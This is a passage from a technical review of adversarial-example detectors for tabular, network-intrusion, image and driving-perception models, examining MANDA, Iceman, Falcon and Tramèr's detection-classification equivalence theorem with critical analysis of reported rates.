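FGSM produced many outliers in the four tables with many categories and none in the two that are almost entirely numerical. This is probably because a number can shift slightly, while a category can only change to another value. A defender therefore can't assume that a budget that makes attacks easy to flag in one table will do the same in another.

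The 0% for Electricity is also hard to reconcile with the 60% to 88% in *TabAttackBench*, which used the same attack on the same data. The two papers scaled the columns and defined outliers differently. The later paper's threshold may also be wrong. Its published formula compares the distance with a value meant for the squared distance, which gives a threshold of 15.5 instead of 3.9 for the Electricity data. If the code does the same, only extreme records count as outliers, and the low rates in the table are weak evidence of what a working detector would catch.

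The new attack uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into 8 or 16 numbers and rebuilds it from them. The attacker changes these numbers until the rebuilt record fools the model. Because the network has learned which values usually occur together, the rebuilt records tend to look normal. But He, Stevens and colleagues look for outliers in the same compressed space that the attack uses, which probably favours the attack. A different detector, such as an isolation forest on the original columns, might flag more of the records.

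Rebuilding also changes records that haven't been attacked. On the German loan data, which has only 1,000 records to learn from, the network rebuilt 74% of the category values correctly, so about three of an applicant's 11 categories would change on average. The published method also doesn't hold any column fixed, so it can alter details that the bank already has on file, such as the status of the applicant's account.

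## Detectors for network intrusion systems

A network-traffic log is also a table. Each row describes one flow, an exchange of packets between two machines, with columns such as duration, bytes sent and protocol. An intrusion detection system (IDS) classifies each flow as normal or hostile. An attacker can pad or delay packets until the IDS misclassifies a hostile flow as normal, and a second detector can look for flows altered in this way.

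### Two signals in MANDA

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *MANDA*, first published in 2021 and later extended, combine two signals. The first compares the model's answer with where the flow lies among known data. A separate method spreads labels through the training records, so that records close together, or linked by a chain of close records, get the same label. It gives a new flow a list of probabilities p for "normal" and "hostile", and the IDS gives its own list q. The score is

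score₁ = ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖

The score is zero when the lists are the same and grows as they diverge. Suppose a flow lies among known attacks, so p is (0.1, 0.9), where the first number is the probability of "normal". If the IDS outputs (0.2, 0.8), the score is about 0.004. If an attacker has pushed the IDS's output to (0.8, 0.2), the score is 0.31. The method assumes that a disguised attack should still resemble other attacks, because it still has to do its damage.

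Where normal and hostile records overlap, the neighbours are a poor guide. The second signal therefore tests whether the flow lies near the model's decision boundary. MANDA adds random noise to N copies of the flow and collects the model's answers p₁ to p_N:

score₂ = average of ‖pᵢ‖ − ‖average of pᵢ‖

If all copies get the same answer, the score is zero. If half are labelled "normal" and half "hostile", all with full certainty, the score is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. A simple classifier, trained on clean and adversarial examples, combines the two scores.

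### Detection rates on two datasets

NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a 1999 competition dataset, with 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. CICIDS2017 has about 2.4 million usable flows with 78 columns each. Wang and colleagues altered records with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its repeated version BIM, and C&W. They counted only altered records that fooled the intrusion detection system (IDS). The clean records include network attacks, so a false positive can be an unaltered attack that the IDS missed.

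The table shows detection rates on NSL-KDD at a 5% FPR, for an IDS that separates denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour signal alone | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Noise signal alone | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| MANDA (both signals) | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

In the paper's results table, MANDA has a TPR of 95.93% at a 5% FPR under the C&W attack. The paper's headline result for the same attack and FPR is 98.41%, but the table lists that figure for the neighbour signal alone under BIM. At this FPR, adding the noise signal made detection slightly worse for all three attacks.

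Wang and colleagues plot ROC curves but give no figures below a 5% FPR for this dataset. The published AUCs still limit how high the detection rate can be there. Under BIM, MANDA's AUC is 0.973, although it catches at least 98% of attacks at every FPR above 5%. Nearly all the area above the ROC curve must therefore lie below a 5% FPR, so MANDA can catch at most about 61% of BIM examples at a 1% FPR. The same calculation gives a limit of 86% for FGSM and no useful limit for C&W.

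On CICIDS2017, MANDA caught 95% of adversarial examples at an FPR of 6.7% for FGSM, 7.0% for BIM and 2.5% for C&W. Here the combination did better than the neighbour signal alone, which needed FPRs of 9.1%, 9.4% and 3.8%. The noise signal alone needed an FPR of about 83% for FGSM and BIM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to using one noise level for every boundary, since this IDS also distinguishes types of network attack, and some types lie much closer together than others.

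### Whether the altered traffic would still work

Wang and colleagues limited each change to 5% of the column's range and left categorical columns, such as the protocol, unchanged. In the later version of the paper, they also adjust columns that depend on each other. The C&W attack cut the accuracy of the IDS on NSL-KDD from 90.6% to 42.7% with these limits and to zero without them.

The limits make an altered flow more likely to still work as an attack, but nobody sent one over a network. In the 2021 version, Wang and colleagues say their examples are not yet sequences of packets. In one experiment they altered 200 denial-of-service flows. The 51 that got past the IDS typically had longer connections and fewer connections per second. A denial-of-service attack works by overwhelming its target, so slowing it down may also weaken it.

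The attacker in the 2021 version knows nothing about the detector. The later version adds an attacker who pushes the flow further past the decision boundary, which weakens the noise signal. As the attacker pushed further, the noise signal's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.90, while MANDA's rose from 0.95 to 0.98 because the neighbour signal still worked.

This test does not attack the stronger signal, score₁. An attacker could include score₁ in the search, much as Carlini and Wagner did with the density score. Wang and colleagues argue that a flow resembling normal traffic would no longer be an attack, but this is true only if the columns capture what makes the flow harmful. A slow theft of files, for example, may look much like an ordinary upload.

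### Regions where a small change flips the answer

Many intrusion systems use tree ensembles, such as random forests. Each tree applies tests like "more than 40 packets?", so the ensemble divides the space of possible records into boxes and gives every record in a box the same output. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, Linköping University, 2024) presents Iceman, a detector that uses this structure to find the dangerous boxes in advance.

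For each known record, a verification tool called VoTE examines all possible records that differ from it by at most a small set amount in each column. It keeps splitting this area until the model gives a single answer for each piece. The tool normally stops at the first piece with the wrong answer. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani changed it to continue and save every such piece as a counterexample region. This took 33 to 155 minutes per dataset, and the defender does it once, before the system goes into use.

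When a flow arrives, Iceman counts how many of its columns have values inside the saved ranges, giving more weight to columns that matter more to the model. The algorithm saves the ranges separately for each column and doesn't record which ranges belong to the same region. If one region covers 10 packets in 5 seconds and another covers 100 packets in 50 seconds, a flow of 10 packets in 50 seconds matches in both columns but lies in neither region. The tool's proof about each region therefore doesn't apply to the detector's decisions.

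Combining the model's answer with this check gives four kinds of result:

| Model's answer | Close to a region? | Likely meaning | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | No | Real attack | Top |
| Normal | Yes | Disguised attack | Top |
| Hostile | Yes | False alarm | Lower |
| Normal | No | Normal traffic | No alert |

The third row could help an attacker, who can lower the priority of a detected attack by moving it close to a region associated with false alarms.

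Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on four datasets with equal numbers of altered and unaltered records. The rates below are for the final decision between hostile and normal, after Iceman's correction. They can't be compared directly with MANDA's 5% because they don't measure the share of unaltered records that Iceman flagged as altered.

| Dataset | Largest change, as share of column's range | Hostile records caught | Normal records called hostile |
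|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS (network floods) | 0.01% | 100% | 0% |
| CIC-IoT-2023 (smart devices) | 0.1% | 99% | 4% |
| HCRL (a car's internal network) | 0.015% | 100% | 2% |
| CIC-IoV-2024 (a car's internal network) | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |

Iceman's accuracy was at least 98% on all four datasets. OC-Score, an earlier detector for tree ensembles, came close on the second and third datasets but failed on the other two. Iceman was also 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score.

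The changes in these tests were tiny, and MANDA's attackers could change a column by 10 to 500 times as much. With a limit of 0.01%, a packet count that ranges from 0 to 1,000 could change by 0.1, which is impossible in real traffic because packets come in whole numbers. Some of the altered records came from VoTE, which also built the regions. The attacker knew the type of model and its columns, but no test included an attacker who tried to stay outside the regions.

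Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also report that Iceman cut false alarms on the first three datasets from 7,552, 11,520 and 10,800 to zero. Before the attack, the models on the first and third datasets had an FPR of 0%, so almost all of those false alarms came from normal records that the researchers had altered to look hostile. The zero counts must also leave out some false alarms, since 4% and 2% of normal records in two of the datasets were still labelled hostile. The result provides little evidence about how Iceman affects ordinary false alarms.

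### A re-test on charging stations and sensors

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) tested several published detectors on two small tables. One has six columns describing sessions at electric-vehicle charging stations, and the other has 11 columns of readings from a simulated clean room. The attackers built adversarial examples on their own neural network and used them against six other models. They changed only continuous columns and kept values within valid ranges.

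| Detector | F1, charging stations | F1, clean room |
|---|---|---|
| MANDA | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
| MANDA's neighbour signal alone | 0.29–0.47 | 0.08–0.64 |
| Isolation forest | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| CatBoost trained on adversarial examples | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

The paper gives no FPRs for these detectors. Another method in the paper reached about 85% accuracy while catching few adversarial records, which suggests that about 15% of the test records were adversarial. At that share, flagging every record would give an F1 of 0.26, so MANDA often did little better.

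The re-test differs from MANDA's own tests in ways that may be unfair to MANDA. It uses charging sessions instead of network traffic. Even after the largest changes, most of the models still detected about half of the anomalous sessions, and the re-test probably counts altered records that didn't fool the model. MANDA's main signal is absent on those records because the model and the neighbours agree. Still, the result suggests that MANDA's detection rates don't carry over to other tables without considerable adjustment.

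CatBoost, a tree-based classifier, did far better after training on adversarial examples, including on attacks it hadn't seen. But all four attacks follow the gradient of the same substitute network, so the unseen attacks were similar to the ones used in training. None of the attacks was designed to fool the CatBoost detector itself.

### Newer detectors and real packets

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, reuses the extra-class idea of Grosse and colleagues. A classifier trained on eight attacks sorts flows into normal, hostile and adversarial. The average share of altered attacks that passed as normal fell from 41% to 3%. As Alatawi points out, the attacks altered data columns, not packets. They also were not designed to evade the new detector, and Carlini and Wagner evaded the extra-class method every time when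 their attacks took it into account.

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) tested an attack that alters only the time between packets and turns the changes back into packets. One detector uses a network trained to rebuild normal traffic and checks whether its errors are concentrated in the timing columns. It wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 clean windows of traffic, a false positive rate of 0.005%, and caught 99.7% of altered windows. However, it caught only 28% and 24% for two kinds of attack on a smart light bulb.

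These altered windows existed only in the computer's memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as packet files, which store times in order and in whole microseconds, much of the change disappeared and the IDS scored the traffic almost as it had before the attack. Their second detector still caught 98.6% of the saved windows, with 1 false positive in 1,342, but many of these windows no longer fooled the IDS, so catching them added little protection. Both detectors check the timing columns because the researchers knew that this attack changes them. The researchers leave testing against attackers who know about the detectors to future work.

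### Alerts per day at a 5% false-positive rate

The two best-known modern test datasets give a rough idea of traffic volume. CICIDS2017 has about 2.8 million flows over five days, according to *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026). Its successor from 2018 has over 16 million flows in ten days from a simulated organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers, according to *ST-GAT* (2026). That is about 560,000 and 1.6 million flows a day. If nearly all of them are clean, a detector raises this many false alarms:

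| FPR | 560,000 flows a day | 1.6 million flows a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 5,600 | 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 560 | 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 56 | 160 |

TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 security alerts a day and seven people to handle them, who investigated 37%, or about 1,600. A company that sells security software paid for the survey, so it may somewhat overstate the problem. Even so, MANDA at a 5% FPR would add 6 to 18 times as many alerts as these teams already receive.

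Limiting the extra alerts to a tenth of the current number would require an FPR of about 0.03% on the larger network. The published results for MANDA don't cover rates that low. Iceman's reported FPR is 0%, but the paper rounds to whole percentages, so the true rate could be 0.4%, which would mean 6,400 false alarms a day.

The load could be lower in practice, because real systems can merge related alarms and the test datasets contain floods that inflate the number of flows. But the defender still has to check the flows that the IDS labels normal, which are most of the traffic, because disguised attacks are among them.

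### Old and faulty test data

*ST-GAT* points out that NSL-KDD contains no encrypted traffic. One of the dataset's four groups of columns describes the content of connections, much of which an IDS can't read when the traffic is encrypted. MANDA's results on NSL-KDD therefore rely partly on information that a modern system may not have.

CICIDS2017 is newer but has errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and mislabelled records, and describes corrected versions. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) adds that the creators of CICIDS2017 carried out one of its denial-of-service attacks incorrectly. Wang and colleagues used flows from CICFlowMeter, the tool that caused several of these errors.

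Correcting the data doesn't make the test realistic. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), four intrusion models tested on a corrected version of the data caught at least 99.9% of known, unaltered attacks at a 1% FPR. The paper describes these rates as upper limits because the researchers split individual flows at random between training and test sets. Wang and colleagues split CICIDS2017 the same way, so a test flow may have near copies in the training data. This would especially help MANDA, because its stronger signal depends on neighbouring flows.

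Iceman's datasets are more recent, but on three of the four the original model made almost no errors before the attack, which suggests normal and hostile records were easy to separate. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also warns that results from smart-device data transfer poorly to company networks.

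## Tramèr's proof that detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Most published detection rates come from attacks that the detector's own designers built, so a reader can't easily tell whether a stronger attack would have done better. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. This allows a partial check without a new attack. Researchers know fairly well how robust today's classifiers are, so if a detector's reported rates imply a far more robust classifier, its designers probably didn't attack it hard enough.

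Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. The second is that a classifier that can also reject inputs has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. In 2022, the best classifier trained without extra data reached 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would doubt the first claim. They would probably doubt the second less, because many consider detection the easier task. Tramèr's theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent if computing time is ignored.

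### Robust accuracy with detection

The definition treats the classifier and the detector as one system f, which answers each input with a label or with ⊥, meaning "flagged". The system succeeds on a clean image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

1. f(x) = y
2. f(x̂) is y or ⊥ for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance measure. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images on which the system succeeds. A system that flags everything scores zero because of the first condition.

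Suppose a system gets 6 of 100 clean images wrong and flags another 5. For 30 of the remaining images, an attacker can find an altered version within the budget that the system mislabels and doesn't flag. The system succeeds on the other 59, so its robust accuracy with detection is 59%. Ordinary robust accuracy is defined the same way, but without the ⊥ option.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

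Suppose a system has a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at distance ε. The theorem states that one can build from it a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at ε/2, and with no more errors on clean images than the original system. The new classifier handles an input x̂, which may be altered, as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it flags x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system doesn't flag, and output the label of that input.
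3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose the system succeeds at distance ε on a clean cat photograph x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the system doesn't flag x̂, it must label x̂ "cat", because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the system does flag x̂, the classifier searches for an unflagged input x′. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

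d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ also lies within ε of the original photograph, and its label must be "cat" too. The search always finds an image, because the original photograph lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system doesn't flag it. The classifier therefore outputs "cat" for every x̂ within ε/2 of the photograph, and it is robust at ε/2 on every image where the system was robust at ε.

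Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. If 110 arrives, the sender meant 111 if one bit flipped, but 000 if two did.

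The new classifier is extremely slow. With a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so the search covers up to 9^3,072 images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A faster, gradient-based search could miss the unflagged images, in which case the proof would no longer apply.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a defender can use a classifier that is robust at ε/2 to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector flags an input if the classifier gives a different label to any other input within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker turns the cat photograph into an image that the classifier calls a truck, and the detector doesn't flag it. Then the classifier also calls everything within ε/2 of the altered image a truck, including the point halfway between the altered image and the original. But that point is within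 ε/2 of the original, so the classifier wasn't robust at ε/2 on that photograph.

This direction lowers clean accuracy. The combined system classifies a clean image correctly only if the classifier is robust on it, so the system's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. If the classifier has 79% robust accuracy, the system classifies 79% of clean images correctly.

The simpler of Zhang and colleagues' two detectors applies nearly the same rule but searches the full distance ε. Searching half as far would flag fewer clean images. By the halfway-point argument, an attack within ε could then succeed only if the detector would have flagged the original clean image.

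Limits on classifiers also become limits on detectors. For example, Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. By the theorem, any detector for such a task must then fail at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives this distance as ε/2, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.)

### Checking fourteen published detectors

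Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but the usual error rates give a lower limit on it:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + miss rate + ordinary error)

Ordinary error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The system can fail on an image because the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector flags the clean version, or the detector misses an altered version. Adding the three rates counts some images twice, so the true accuracy may be higher than one minus their sum.

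Tramèr applies the theorem to a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 4.0, they reported a miss rate of at most 19% at a false positive rate of at most 20%, and their classifier had a 5% error rate on unperturbed images. The theorem gives a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56% at a budget of 2.0, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

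On MNIST, the same group tested with a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace one genuine digit with another, and no detector can flag the replacement without raising false alarms.

A 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues had an implied robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. That would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The 30% may be a little low, because its developers probably trained that classifier for a budget of 0.5, the usual one for ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, but better training is unlikely to close a 45-point gap.

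Tramèr applied this test to 14 detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The exceptions were the detectors of Roth and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues. The table shows nine of the 14.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Implied accuracy with detection at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
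| Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| One detector per class (Yin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
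| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| PCA score (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Nine of the 12 exceeded the best classifier by more than ten points, and the other three by between two and seven. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described for false mathematical proofs, which is when a proof's method would also prove something much stronger and its authors never mention it. None of the 14 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

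The figures are high mainly because most of the papers used only static attacks. Tramèr treats the resulting rates as estimates of the worst case, though some of the detectors' designers may not have intended them that way. The count of 12 therefore shows how far static rates can be from worst-case rates.

A detector can also come close to passing the test and still be useless, because the test only exposes claims that are too good. The extra-class method exceeded the best classifier by only four points, and Carlini and Wagner later evaded it every time.

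Certified methods give a cleaner comparison because their figures are proven. In 2020, the best certified classifier on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector published in 2021 reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. These results suggest that a detector can achieve about the same robust accuracy as a classifier at twice the perturbation budget, as the theorem predicts, but the evidence is only two pairs of numbers from one dataset.

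### Two detectors from 2026

The same test also applies to Falcon, which compares a classifier's answers before and after adding noise, and to the verifier, a second network trained on adaptive attacks. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, under adaptive attack.

| | Falcon | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 5.25% | 7.0% |
| FPR | 5.0% | 5.55% |
| Miss rate | 33.5% | 57.2% |
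| Sum | 43.8% | 69.8% |
| Robust accuracy with detection, at least | 56% | 30% |

Both lower limits are below the 79% that a classifier had reached at 4/255 by 2022, but the two detectors' true figures could be much higher than these limits. If the attacks fool the classifier nearly every time, there is also an upper limit, because the system then fails on every image that the classifier mislabels and on the share of the rest that the detector misses. The upper limit is 94.75% × 66.5% = 63% for Falcon and about 40% for the verifier. Both upper limits are well below 79%, so neither result is implausible.

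Classifiers have improved since 2022, which makes the test easier to pass. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in *RobustBench*, a model table kept by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.7%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

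*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher top figure, 75.3%, for a model called MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues list MeanSparse at 73.1%, probably because they use the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, while Bunzel uses only AutoAttack's result. The newest models in both lists date from 2024, so better ones may exist.

RobustBench doesn't test CIFAR-10 models at 4/255, the budget to compare with a detector at 8/255. The best model's robust accuracy at 4/255 must be at least the 73.7% it reaches at 8/255, because a smaller budget can only help the defender, and it is probably much higher. In *SDM* (2026), a standard attack on one defended classifier succeeded 57% of the time at 8/255 and 32% at 4/255. The 2022 classifier with 79% at 4/255 had a clean accuracy of about 88.5% and a robust accuracy of about 64% at 8/255, judging by its closest match in RobustBench. About 40% of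 its drop in accuracy came in the first half of the budget. If the same holds for today's best model, its robust accuracy at 4/255 is about 86%.

These figures also allow a direct comparison at 8/255 between detectors and classifiers that have no detector:

| System | Clean images answered correctly | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and its classifier | at least 90% | 56–63%, with detection |
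| Verifier and its classifier | at least 87% | 30–40%, with detection |
| Average of 98 robust classifiers | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| Best classifier in RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The best robust classifier beats both detectors under attack, even though it can't flag inputs. Its clean accuracy is also higher than either detector's minimum. The comparison is a little unfair to Falcon, because Falcon can protect a classifier that its user can't retrain and because training the best robust classifier took an enormous amount of computing.

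### Falcon at 75/255

Shen and colleagues also reported an AUC of 0.875 for Falcon under adaptive attack at 75/255. They give no detection rate at that budget, but the AUC is enough for a rough limit. Let J be the largest gap between TPR and FPR at any threshold. The TPR then never exceeds FPR + J, which means that

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)² / 2

For an AUC of 0.875, J must be at least 0.5. At some threshold, then, the FPR and the miss rate add up to at most 50%. If the test used CIFAR-10, where the ordinary error is 5.25%, the robust accuracy with detection is at least about 45% at 75/255. (The graph doesn't name its dataset. On ImageNet-1000, where the classifier makes more errors, the limit would be about 29%.)

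By the theorem, someone could then build a classifier with 45% robust accuracy at 37.5/255. A standard attack on the defended classifier in *SDM* succeeded 99.6% of the time at only 24/255. A classifier trained for larger budgets would resist attacks better, but the task itself may become impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study with people and estimated that, even at 8/255, about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The share is probably much larger at 37.5/255, which is nearly five times that budget.

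A weak attack in this test is a far more likely explanation than a breakthrough in classification by Falcon. Falcon's figure of 56% to 63% at 8/255 passes the test, but it is also in doubt because the smaller budgets used the same kinds of attack.

### Objections to the test

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to build. If very slow classifiers can be much more robust than practical ones, a detector could imply one without any breakthrough. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether they can, but argues that current methods lack data more than computing power. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. The construction uses the detector as it is and needs no additional training data.

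Later results support this only in part. Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger models and more synthetic images both raise robust accuracy, but slowly. They estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips, even with unlimited data. That estimate is for training, however, while the classifier in the proof does its computing each time it classifies an input.

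Published rankings also provide little evidence about classifiers of that kind. Croce and colleagues don't accept defences that run an optimisation loop for each input, because these often make attacks harder to run without being much more robust. The classifier in the proof runs such a search, so the best known figures at ε/2 are for fast classifiers. For certified methods, Tramèr agrees that slowness could help, since a defender with enough time can certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby input.

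According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), detecting adversarial examples and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification, but Gluch and Goldwasser proved in 2025 that detection is strictly harder for some generative tasks, such as producing text. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) explains the difference. An image has one right label, so a defender who can work it out can flag any model answer that disagrees. A generative task can have many good answers, so a disagreement doesn't show that the model is wrong.

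The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and is the same in both directions. The size of an adversarial patch, measured as a block of neighbouring pixels, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker pastes a 5 × 5 patch into one corner of a 32 × 32 image and then another into the opposite corner. Each step has size 25, for a total of 50, but the smallest single square that covers both patches is the whole image, with a size of 1,024. The proof therefore fails for this measure.

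The costs of changing tabular data often don't form a true distance, because they can depend on the direction of the change. Suppose an attacker lowers a reported income for $1, and raising it again would cost $100. A search that spends at most $50 from the altered record can't get back to the original, so the classifier may find no record on which to base a label. If changing a column always costs the same in both directions, as in Kireev and colleagues' estimates for devices and email providers, the costs form a true distance and the theorem holds.

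Tramèr states the converse for any distance, but its proof also needs a point halfway between the original and the altered input. Photographs have such points, at least approximately, but payment records that differ in card type don't, because no card type is halfway between two others. If a new card costs $20, a detector that searches within $10 finds no other card and never flags the change.

The theorem concerns attackers who find the worst change for every image, and many real attackers don't. Falcon caught 93.8% of ImageNet-1000 images altered by unmodified AutoAttack, at a 5% FPR. With a clean accuracy of 78.8%, this gives a limit of about 68% at 8/255. In Bunzel's chart of robust ImageNet classifiers, none exceeds 64% at 4/255, so this static rate fails the test. Falcon's 60.5% detection rate against adaptive attacks gives a limit of 34% and passes.

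Shen and colleagues could still be right that Falcon catches 93.8% of these images, because the theorem does not limit how well a detector can do against attackers who run AutoAttack unchanged.

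## Using a detector together with a more robust model

By Tramèr's theorem, a detector is roughly equivalent to a classifier that withstands changes half as large, but the theorem does not establish how much a system gains from having both. Researchers often recommend the combination without testing it. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026), for example, describes detection as a complement to robust models but reports no detection rate or false-positive rate. A group working on driving systems argued more precisely in 2022 that the network itself only has to withstand small changes because a detector can handle large ones.

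### Matching edges in driving scenes

In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) protect a network that estimates how far away every point in a camera frame is and labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. In a clean frame, a car's outline appears in the same place in the photograph, the depth map and the labels. An attack corrupts both outputs, so the outlines no longer match.

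The detector extracts the edges from all three and compares them in pairs. It flags the frame if the match falls below a threshold for at least two of the three pairs. The researchers set the threshold to give a 5% FPR. They also trained the network to produce matching edges on clean frames. On KITTI, one of their two sets of driving images, this training raised the detection rate for fast-gradient changes of size 8 from 70% to 97%.

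They measure size as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the percentage of frames flagged at each size.

| Change to the frame | KITTI: 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Cityscapes: 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 | 37 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
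| Random Gaussian noise | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Random black and white pixels | 6 | 6 | 12 | 99 | 4 | 11 | 65 | 100 |

Klingner and colleagues conclude that the detector reliably catches changes of 8 or more, so the network only has to withstand changes up to a limit between 4 and 8. The Cityscapes figures support this for all three attacks. On KITTI, 29% of PGD frames and 38% of Orthogonal-PGD frames escaped detection at size 8, so the limit there is closer to 16. The researchers point out that PGD changes of 4 or less can badly mislead the network without setting off the detector, and suggest more robust training to cover that range.

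A 5% FPR is high for a car. The system processes 20 frames a second, so it would wrongly flag one clean frame a second on average.

Klingner and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to keep the edges consistent while spoiling both outputs. On KITTI at size 8, the detector caught 76% to 77% of these frames, compared with 74% when the attacker ignored the detector. They conclude that the detector "cannot be fooled" even by an attacker with full knowledge. But they don't report whether the attack made the edges any more consistent, so the optimisation may have failed. All their attacks tried to cause as much error as possible. An attacker who made one pedestrian disappear from both the depth map and the labels would leave those two outputs consistent with each other and the rest of the frame almost unchanged.

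Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare objects instead of edges. One model draws boxes around objects, and another traces their outlines. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The score is the harmonic mean of the shares of each model's detections that match. If the first model detects ten objects, the second detects eight and six match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The detector flags frames with low scores.

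All 30 pairs of models tested on 1,000 driving images had an AUC above 85% at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each attack targeted only one of the two models. It often degraded the other model's output as well, but in a different way, so the outputs still disagreed. No attack was designed to make both models wrong in the same way, which is the obvious next step for an attacker who knows about the check.

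### Attacks on a robust model can be harder to flag

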